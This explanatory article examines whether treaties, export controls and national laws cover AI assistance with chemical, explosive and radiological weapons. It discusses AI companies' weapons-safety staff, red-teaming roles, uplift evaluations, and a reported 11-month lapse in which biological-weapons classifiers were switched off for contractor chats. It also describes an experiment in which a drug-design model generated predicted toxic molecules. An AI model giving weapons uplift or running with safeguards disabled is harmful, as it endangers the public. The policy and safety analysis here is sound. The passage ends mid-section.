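# AI and chemical, explosive and radiological weapons: what treaties, export controls and national laws cover

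## The weapons, the kinds of rule, and the claim that no treaty applies

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, including some chemistry and physics relevant to weapons. The companies that build the models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and hire people with weapons backgrounds to check that they do. Governments were controlling chemical, explosive and radiological weapons long before such models existed. The press took up the question of whether those controls cover help from AI in March 2026, when the BBC reported that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was looking for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) relayed the report on 17 March. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents a BBC programme on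 AI, told the broadcaster that there was "no international treaty or other regulation for this type of work", or for the use of AI with such weapons. She added, "All of this is happening out of sight." Rachel Sim's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns* printed the statement in full.

Hare claimed that no legal rule exists and that nobody outside sees the work. These claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. A company can work in secret under a strict law, or publish everything even though no law requires it.

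Hare's legal claim is also broader than it first appears. "This type of work" means what a company's own staff do with weapons information, while "the use of AI with these types of weapons" covers use by anyone. "Other regulation" includes national law, so a search for treaties cannot settle the claim. The Jerusalem Post repeated the claim as fact in a narrower form, that no treaty or comparable global framework exists, which is much easier to defend. It would be unfair to Hare to read a remark to a reporter as a legal brief, but the claim is worth examining closely because people now quote it as if it settled the matter.

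Whether existing rules cover AI depends largely on whether a rule has to mention AI to apply. No statute against poisoning mentions search engines, but these statutes still apply to a poisoner who used one.

### Three weapons, three legal positions

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical or its precursor (an ingredient in making it) intended for a purpose that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits, or a device made to release it. Because the definition depends on intended purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion, an otherwise lawful industrial chemical becomes a weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose. The injury comes from the chemical's effect on the body, not from blast or fire. The Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use these weapons in any circumstances. Javaid Iqbal Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms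 Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, puts the membership of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, at 193 states.

Specialists often add high-yield explosives, those able to cause mass casualties, to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear group (CBRN), making it CBRNE. Explosives are the only member of that group in ordinary daily use. Quarries and demolition firms set them off under licence, and armies use them lawfully within the laws of war and a few treaties on particular munitions, such as anti-personnel mines. The law therefore cannot make explosives illegal in themselves and has to consider who holds them, with what permit and for what purpose. A 1997 UN convention on terrorist bombings requires its parties to punish people who bomb public places, and its definition of a lethal device includes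 devices that spread toxic chemicals or radioactive material.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. If it uses a conventional explosive to do this, it is called a dirty bomb. No treaty bans radiological weapons as such, and a 1979 draft never became a treaty. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires parties to criminalize making or using such a device with intent to kill or to do serious damage. But that convention deals with individuals and leaves armed forces in wartime to the general laws of war, so a state that built a radiological weapon for its own army would face no prohibition written for that weapon.

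### Whom each kind of rule binds

A treaty binds the states that join it. It applies to private individuals only through the national laws those states pass to implement it, so a chemist in Lyon or Ohio is subject to French or American law, not to the OPCW.

A Security Council resolution can bind every UN member, including those that stayed out of a treaty. The most important one here is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004. It obliges all states to prohibit non-state actors (terrorist groups above all, but also smugglers and companies) from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to prohibit assistance with those acts. It does not cover radiological weapons or conventional explosives. International law therefore does reach private actors, through the duties it places on states. A government that let a company knowingly help a terrorist make a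 chemical weapon would breach the resolution, whatever tool the company used.

Export-control groups are looser arrangements in which member governments agree on lists of items to control, including some software and technical data as well as physical goods. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and weapons uses. These agreements have no legal force of their own, but exporters must comply once their government writes the lists into its licensing law.

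Criminal statutes bind people directly and, in many countries, companies too. The United States, for instance, has separate offences for chemical weapons and for devices that disperse radioactive material. Guilt under such statutes usually depends on what the accused knew or intended.

New AI statutes bind developers, the companies that train and offer general-purpose models. Sofi names three: California's SB-53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. He says they require developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, but that none deals specifically with developers' in-house tests of weapons knowledge. Sofi is arguing for mandatory disclosure of those tests, so his claim that no statute deals specifically with them needs checking against the text of each law. Even if he is right, the statutes count as "other regulation".

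The last kind of rule is the voluntary company policy, which binds a company only for as long as it chooses. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. Earlier versions, as Sofi recounts, committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a set capability threshold. No outsider could have enforced that commitment. The third version, released in February 2026, replaces it with public goals that Anthropic itself calls non-binding. The company's stated reason was that one developer's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on, which may well be right.

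Governments also write voluntary rules for companies. In October 2026, for example, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

### Four actors

Asking whether "a rule exists" gets nowhere until one also asks whose conduct it governs. Four actors matter.

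Criminal law best suits the user, the person who seeks help from a model, because courts have always dealt with people who plan harm. Proving that a user plans harm is difficult, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question.

The developer whose model gives the help is a harder case. The company normally does not want this to happen and has built safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and account rules) to prevent it. If they fail, the company has probably not committed an offence that requires knowledge or intent. Any duty to have built better safeguards would have to come from an AI statute or from a lawsuit over the damage.

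Another group is the developer's safety staff, the employees and contractors who test what a model knows about weapons and design its refusals. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes one such post at Anthropic, an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. For protective reasons, these staff handle information that would look alarming if anyone else had it. Hare began her remark with them, asking whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about chemicals and explosives.

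States make and enforce every binding rule in the list above. They may also use AI models in their own defence work, where rules on AI tend not to apply, as the treaty texts show.

### Materials can be counted, answers cannot

Most weapons controls apply to physical materials. Officials can inspect, weigh or license a toxic chemical when it leaves a plant, crosses a border or goes into storage, and they can check radioactive sources and commercial explosives at similar points. An AI model's answer passes through none of these points. The user can copy it easily, and the only record of the request may be on the developer's servers.

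Sofi shows what this means for the OPCW. The organisation has inspectors and a verification system backed by international law, and in March 2026 it published a report on how AI bears on the Convention. But it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over the results of its model tests or consult the OPCW's secretariat before a release. Lists of controlled substances have a related weakness, because officials cannot list a molecule that nobody has thought of yet. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with existential risks from AI, counts models that can generate novel chemicals among the developments that complicate chemical weapons regulation.

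The older rules remain useful here. A person with perfect instructions still needs materials, and the controls on those materials apply exactly as before. Export law covers some technical data, and the law on accomplices covers advice given knowingly. The rules are weakest between a dangerous question and the first physical step, a narrower gap than Hare's wording suggests, especially when a machine gives the answer and the company behind it intended no harm.

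### AI treaty law in December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its general duties cover matters such as human dignity, transparency, democratic processes and accountability for harm, and none of them names a weapon (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe's accompanying *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI.

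A lawyer could still argue that the convention covers weapons, because mass poisoning violates the right to life and each party must address risks to human rights from private companies' AI systems. But each party chooses how to address them. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures".

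Article 3 then takes a good deal away:

- A party need not apply the convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use falls outside, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
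- "Matters relating to national defence" are out of scope altogether, with no condition attached.

These exemptions put much of the AI activity relevant to weapons outside the convention. The defence exclusion covers a state that uses AI in a military chemical or radiological programme, so any limit on that programme has to come from other law. The research exemption covers much of what safety staff do, because they test models before release. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal analysis, calls the security exemption a blanket exemption and points out that, under the Explanatory Report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. A private developer that tests a model for a security agency could therefore fall under it too.

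None of this has legal effect yet. Thomas Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. No other ratification appears to have followed by December. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

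Even if the convention came into force now, it would not bind the United States, which has signed but not ratified it, or China, which has not signed. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

That scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance both stem from a General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a digital governance project. Neither body is negotiating rules on AI and weapons or has the mandate to do so.

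The panel's 40 members review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. In their preliminary report, from July 2026, they warn that novices may come to misuse AI in fields from fraud and cybersecurity to biotechnology. The examples in its executive summary do not include chemical, explosive or radiological weapons. The panel also says that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, which would make any treaty on the subject harder to enforce.

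The Dialogue is a meeting, which the United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the two co-chairs wrote a summary of it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as human rights, the protection of children, international cooperation, capacity and unequal access to AI. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

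The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". That rules out a state's military programme but does not obviously rule out a terrorist's use of a chatbot, so the Dialogue could address both the user and the developer if governments wanted it to.

The UN discusses military AI on a separate track, which has mostly focused on issues other than chemical, explosive and radiological weapons. *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025), an event notice from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that debate on the spread of AI has centred on autonomous weapons and that the wider risks remain relatively underexplored. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* encourages dialogue and acknowledges national strategies and norms in its preamble, but General Assembly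 resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

In autumn 2025 a coalition of experts, including figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by late 2026, and argued for a binding treaty modelled on those covering nuclear testing and biological weapons. The National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats* reported the call, along with doubts from Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House that the new UN bodies would have much real power. The coalition's deadline has now arrived, and governments have not given either UN body the mandate it would need to negotiate such a treaty.

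## The weapons specialists hired by AI companies

The job advertisement that prompted the BBC report, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, had been public for about two months before the press covered it. Anthropic posted it on 13 January 2026, according to a copy on one job board, and put it on LinkedIn in about the second week of March, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). Anthropic was advertising the post again on 28 April.

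### The advertisements

The specialist Anthropic hires for this job designs tests of what Claude can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and describes how someone might misuse that ability. The specialist also works with engineers on systems that detect misuse and responds quickly to dangerous queries. Anthropic was looking for someone with a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, five to eight or more years of work in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of how explosives are used in dirty bombs. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000.

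Anthropic lists the years of experience among the things that may make someone a good fit, although Cyber Daily and Sofi both describe them as a requirement. It sets a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience as the minimum and encourages people who do not meet every item to apply. It would also welcome candidates who have worked for the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a national laboratory or a defence contractor.

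The second advertisement in the March coverage was for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. The job is on the company's Preparedness team, which handles extreme risks from its models. The researcher builds tests of dangerous capabilities, keeps existing tests up to date, advises on where to set danger thresholds and supplies material for system cards, the documents developers publish at a model's release to report its tests and safeguards. Axios reports a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, while Cyber Daily puts the top of the range at $455,000.

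The two roles are not very alike, though Sofi calls them near-identical. OpenAI wanted experience in machine-learning engineering or another technical field relevant to AI risk, and a habit of thinking like an attacker. Despite the job title, it did not ask for any background in chemistry or biology. Anthropic wanted a weapons expert to set policy and look at what users were doing. Two other OpenAI posts are closer to Anthropic's. The *Model Policy Manager* would decide how models should respond to requests about chemical synthesis, among other things. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an expert in biological and chemical risks, would lead deliberate attempts to get past the company's own safeguards.

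By July Axios had counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people who would prevent misuse of its models. That figure seems to include analysts of financial scams and cybercrime as well as weapons. Two of the posts, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), cover the weapons discussed here. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), added in August, covers everything from firearms to autonomous systems that choose their own targets. All three pay the same as the chemical weapons post.

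### What the specialists do all day

As part of the work, a specialist writes test questions or tasks, decides what a dangerous answer would contain, and grades the model's responses. The tests are meant to show whether the model gives a novice real help or only repeats what any textbook contains, and it takes someone who knows the subject to tell the difference.

Other specialists decide what a model should refuse. This is difficult because most weapons knowledge is dual-use. Anthropic tells applicants for its conventional weapons post that it is hard to draw a clear boundary, since the same capabilities serve civilian engineering. Engineers then have to turn the specialist's judgement into something software can apply to a huge number of conversations.

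The third job is reviewing flagged use. Anthropic expects its radiological and nuclear analysts to read real conversations and decide quickly whether each is harmless research or a credible attempt to do harm. They also investigate suspected violations, document the evidence and share on-call duty. The academic requirement is lower than for the chemical weapons post (an undergraduate degree in a physics-related field, or relevant experience), but Anthropic also requires experience of content moderation or similar work on a large platform. A separate post, Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, involves detecting and disrupting misuse across all the CBRNE categories.

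A biological case from September 2026 shows how such reviews can end. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company had banned several accounts over eight months, according to Common Dreams, which also quoted Representative Greg Casar's complaint that the country was relying on AI corporations to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Casar is not neutral, since he wants a ban on superintelligent AI, but "voluntarily" fairly describes how the company came to impose those bans.

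An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly recruits experts in particular harms to stress-test its systems before a model goes live. The spokesperson added that the alarming job titles are deliberate, because naming the exact harm attracts the right candidates.

### Does the work itself spread weapons knowledge?

The News International's *Anthropic bolsters 'responsible AI' guardrails against chemical and explosive threat risks* reported a more specific version of Hare's question about AI systems and sensitive information, the worry that training a model to recognise weapons data gives it that data.

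The objection is not very strong in that form. The models have already learned some of the relevant science, and asking a model a question in a test has no lasting effect on it, because its weights change only in training. Training does need examples of dangerous requests, but developers can use many of these to train a separate filter, called a classifier, that screens conversations and does not write replies to users.

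The specialists and the files are a better reason for concern. A good set of test questions with expert answers is sensitive, as are written accounts of how an attacker might proceed and logs of what users asked. A company that employs specialists in every type of weapon gathers all this material in one place, where a thief could steal it or a careless employee could leak it.

Work inside a company can also happen without the usual safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The lapse concerned biological weapons, not the three types covered here, but it came from the company's arrangements for its own contractors. That is much closer to what Hare was asking about than a model that learns too much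 from its tests.

### Which law applies to the staff

Of the legal requirements reflected in the March advertisements, the clearest is OpenAI's restriction of its post to "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. OpenAI explains that the job may require access to technology or technical data controlled under two sets of US export rules. The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods and information, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco may count as a "deemed export", even though the technology never leaves the country.

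Anthropic set no such condition for its chemical weapons post and offered to sponsor visas. Both companies are subject to the same law, so the difference must come from what the staff will handle or how each employer deals with the risk. Anthropic could, for example, apply for a licence when it hires a foreigner or keep controlled data away from that person. The advertisements do not show which explanation is correct. Export law governs who may see certain information, but it does not regulate how well that person tests a model or whether anyone acts on the result.

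Apart from export law, few laws cover this work. US law requires licences for people who make or deal in explosives and for those who hold significant radioactive sources, and it puts special controls on the most dangerous chemicals, but someone who writes test questions and reads conversations does not handle any of these materials. There is no federal licence or register for people who test AI models for weapons knowledge, and no inspector is assigned to visit them. Criminal liability depends on knowledge and intent, so someone who writes refusal rules to prevent harm is unlikely to face it.

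Specialists who leave a government weapons laboratory must still, by law, protect the classified information they learned there. Anthropic may have had this duty in mind when it asked candidates for the conventional weapons post to be able to analyse weapons "using only open sources".

A weapons specialist at an AI company usually needs no personal licence, and neither does a chemist at a plant that makes chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. But the chemist's employer is subject to inspection, while the AI company is not. Above set quantities, the company that runs the plant must declare its production to the government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW, and inspectors may then come to check it.

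The Chemical Weapons Convention sets what OPCW inspectors may examine, bars them from taking instructions from any government and requires them to protect what they learn. They report to the OPCW, not to the plant they inspect. A specialist at Anthropic or OpenAI, by contrast, examines the employer's own product on the employer's instructions, and the duty of confidence in the employment contract mainly protects the employer.

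Professional ethics do little to fill the gap. The OPCW endorsed the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists in 2015, but they are voluntary. Anthropic has a policy that protects employees from retaliation if they report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February, it expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to make informal inquiries (Anthropic, 2026). This protection is useful, but it covers breaches of a policy that the company wrote and can change.

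### Which weapons the company policies name

Anthropic employs people to work on chemical, explosive and radiological weapons, but of these three, its main risk policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds only for chemical weapons. The version in force from 8 July 2026 has two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

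A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview to have likely crossed this threshold, because the model could give specific information that saves even experts substantial time. Anthropic responded with stronger classifiers, limits on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible".

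It is hard to tell from that verdict how much the model would help with a chemical attack. The threshold covers chemical and biological weapons together, so a model can cross it by helping with biological weapons alone.

The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Until May 2026, the threshold covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a top specialist.

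A footnote in the policy further limits CB-2 to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Poisons do not spread from person to person as a virus does, so it is difficult to imagine a chemical weapon on that scale. Although CB-2 formally covers chemical weapons, in practice it is a threshold for biological weapons.

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, on the October 2024 version, describes a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added another CBRN threshold, for help to state weapons programmes. The two current weapons thresholds mention neither radiological devices nor explosives.

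A reasonable explanation is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A dirty bomb or a truck bomb would be terrible but would cause neither. The company deals with lesser harms through its Usage Policy, the rules for customers that its analysts enforce. But the thresholds determine what the company commits to assess and defend in public, and they do not require it to report how much Claude would help someone build a bomb, even though it pays people to assess this.

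OpenAI's approach has a similar gap. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes biological and chemical capabilities one of three "Tracked Categories", where set capability levels trigger specific safeguards. Nuclear and radiological risks are only a "Research Category". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that such areas could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and that OpenAI is still developing tests for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four CBRN types. OpenAI wrote that document to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations, which suggests that law can lead a company to cover more risks in its written policies. None of these lists includes explosives.

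The other large developers also disagree about which weapons to cover. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single threshold for CBRN as a whole, while the 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered chemical and biological weapons but not radiological ones. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework listed all four CBRN types as a danger, but the weapons benchmarks it relied on tested biology and chemistry. None of the three frameworks set a threshold for explosives.

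Even where two companies name the same weapon, their results are hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers define novices differently, test different stages of an attack and score results in different ways. It also cites STREAM, a reporting standard whose creators found that no model report met all their criteria for chemical and biological tests.

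### A test that found radiological uplift

Most of this team worked at Amazon, and their study gives a reason to take the missing weapons seriously. They measured "uplift", or how much better a non-expert plans an attack with a model than with public tools alone. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject, though the nuclear scenarios required no background. Each participant wrote a plan on paper for an assigned scenario aimed at causing at least 100 casualties.

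The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first planned with an ordinary search engine and did nothing more. The second planned with the model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group each came from. To test whether the model helped people create a plan, the researchers compared the second group's plans with the first group's plans and the third group's first drafts. To test whether it helped people revise a plan, they compared the third group's two drafts.

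In some cases the experts rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as expert teaching. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological domain. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for that domain, and OpenAI's 2025 framework does not track it.

This single study tested one company's model before release, and the results informed decisions about safeguards, so it does not show what the public could get from the finished product. A plan that scores well on paper is also far from a working device. But companies that leave radiological weapons out of their thresholds presumably assume that models add little there, and this study, the only controlled comparison of all four types discussed here, suggests otherwise. It did not cover explosives.

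### Sofi's argument about private arms control

Sofi sees the advertisements as a sign that the AI industry is building its own arms control system because no law requires one, and that nobody outside the companies oversees it. He compares the new staff to verification officers at international bodies, but those officers work within treaties and answer to governments, while a company's specialists answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market. Managers can overrule the specialists for commercial reasons or dismiss them. The specialists have no formal duty to share their findings with the OPCW, and Sofi thinks no government has counterparts with comparable technical expertise.

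He adds that the companies have concentrated on pandemics and have given less systematic attention to chemical attacks, improvised explosives and radiological devices, which are more accessible to a motivated attacker. The thresholds described above support his claim. So does a January essay, quoted by Axios, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named biological attacks as the most worrying of many scenarios.

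The comparison with verification officers is the weakest part of the argument. A verification officer checks someone else's declarations, while a company's safety staff look for faults in their employer's product, much as a carmaker's crash engineers do. Nobody would object to crash engineers answering to the carmaker, but people would object if no outside body ever checked the cars. Sofi's case is stronger as an argument for outside checks on AI companies' products.

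His main evidence is the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the first policy rested on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which no one had doubted. A promise to stop, even an unenforceable one, is much more useful to outsiders than the freedom to stop, because critics can publicly hold a company to a promise.

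Yet the same rewrite added things that sit badly with the claim that Anthropic answers to nobody. It must now publish Risk Reports, which set out its models' capabilities, the ways people might misuse them, the safeguards in place and its estimate of the overall risk. It may redact sensitive details, and it aims to put the reports before independent reviewers. At the end of April, a few weeks after Sofi's article, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. (The trust is a body that the company set up to choose some of its directors.)

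The August 2026 Risk Report is the best test so far of whether any of this matters. In it, Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers and, as Constantin reported, downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. A company that only wanted good publicity would hardly have volunteered that. The reporting system revealed an embarrassing fact that no outsider could have discovered, which counts against Sofi's view. But the lapse had lasted 11 months, and Anthropic chose when and how the public learned of it.

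The outside review is also weaker for weapons than it first appears. In its July policy, Anthropic plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outsider review the Risk Reports, but this plan appears beside the threshold for models that can automate AI research and not beside either weapons threshold. For CB-2, the company instead plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations. These plans can change quickly; Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

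Sofi proposes that developers be required to submit their CBRN test results to an outside body with the expertise to judge them, instead of choosing what to publish on their own blogs. The rule would apply to the whole industry, and developers would have formal, lasting channels to institutions such as the OPCW. Anthropic states a similar view in its policy, that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Sofi cites, concluded that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation, and found that it does less than its own reasoning calls for.

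Confidential submission to an expert body has an advantage over publication. A detailed report on how far a model can help with a chemical weapon could help someone make one, so companies have a good reason not to publish it. That risk also gives them a convenient excuse for withholding their results, which they would lose if an expert body received the full results in confidence.

However, the proposal would require companies to disclose tests but not to run them. A company that never tests its model on radiological devices would have nothing to submit, so the law would also have to specify what developers must test. The proposal also omits explosives from the tests it covers, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, although Sofi lists improvised explosive attacks among the neglected threats and begins his article with an advertisement that has explosives in its title.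 The OPCW could not fill this gap, because its expertise is in chemical weapons and its mandate does not cover ordinary bombs or radioactive material.

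## The Chemical Weapons Convention and AI-designed toxic molecules

The best-known demonstration that AI could help design chemical weapons used a drug-design model rather than a chatbot. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described it in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses software to look for new medicines. Invernizzi worked at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The laboratory holds regular conferences on how new science may affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and it asked the company to speak at one about how someone could misuse its technology. The company's staff had not thought much about this before, so they tried misusing their own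 model.

In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents and others were new.

Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers did not check whether or how a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures were predictions, which can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those the model learned from. Many poisons would also make poor weapons. The experiment shows that finding candidates has become quick and cheap, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would help someone build a working weapon. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the expert group that later advised the organisation on AI, similarly concludes that in some configurations such models reduce the expertise a person needs to search for dangerous chemicals.

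The four authors wanted to warn other scientists, and nobody involved intended to make a weapon. The experiment is therefore a useful test of the Chemical Weapons Convention's scope.

### What the Convention forbids

Under Article I, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, to transfer them to anyone, to use them, or to make military preparations to use them. It also may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention forbids. "Anyone" includes other states, companies, armed groups and individuals.

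Article I has no defence exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention. A government that used an AI model to design a nerve agent for its army would break Article I, just as it would if its chemists designed the agent without AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds the United States and China, which the AI convention does not. Heydenrych writes in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that all but four UN member states have joined. The four are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Hare's remark that no international treaty covers the use of AI with these weapons is therefore wrong about states that want to use AI in a chemical weapons programme.

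Article II limits the general purpose criterion by exempting toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, but only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as law enforcement and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. They also include protective purposes, which the Convention defines as those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Outsiders can use the condition on types and quantities to check a claimed purpose, since a laboratory testing gas masks, for example, would not need a warehouse full of nerve agent.

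The Convention lists chemicals in schedules, but a chemical does not have to be listed to be a weapon. When Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the attack counted as a use of chemical weapons even though the agent was not on any schedule. Members added agents of that family in 2019, and the change took effect the next year.

In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that samples from the remains of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also make. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, replied that anyone who uses a toxic chemical to kill or harm through its toxicity is using a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin or method of production. He repeated this to the organisation's governing council in March (*Opening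 Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). By the same reasoning, it should not matter whether a person or an AI program designed the molecule.

Under Article VI, members must take the measures necessary to ensure that people on their territory develop, produce and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. This duty covers all toxic chemicals, whether or not the convention lists them. The same article sets up the system of declarations and inspections, which covers far less.

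Article VII requires each member state to pass laws that apply the Convention to private people and companies. Those laws must make it a crime to do anything the Convention forbids states to do, and must cover the member's own nationals abroad. Arias told the Council that the article also requires members to be able to investigate an alleged attack themselves.

### The American statute

The United States carries out the Article VII duty mainly through section 229 of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1998. The section makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It is also a crime to knowingly assist or induce another person "in any way" to do so, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The section applies to companies as well as individuals. Its definition of a chemical weapon follows the Convention's,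 with similar exceptions for peaceful and protective purposes. A court can impose any number of years in prison, or a life or death sentence if someone dies.

The Supreme Court has read the statute more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used it against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on the belongings of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a federal chemical weapons case. The statute still covers mass poisoning, but after *Bond* American judges will probably hesitate to apply it to conduct far from what most people would call chemical warfare.

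The statute needs no amendment to cover people who use AI to try to poison others. Someone who asks a model to design a poison for an attack, and then starts to gather what the plan requires, is attempting to develop or produce a chemical weapon. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and a substantial step towards the crime, and it is uncertain whether typed questions alone would be enough. If the user did go further, the questions would be good evidence of intent.

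### Can a design on a computer count as development?

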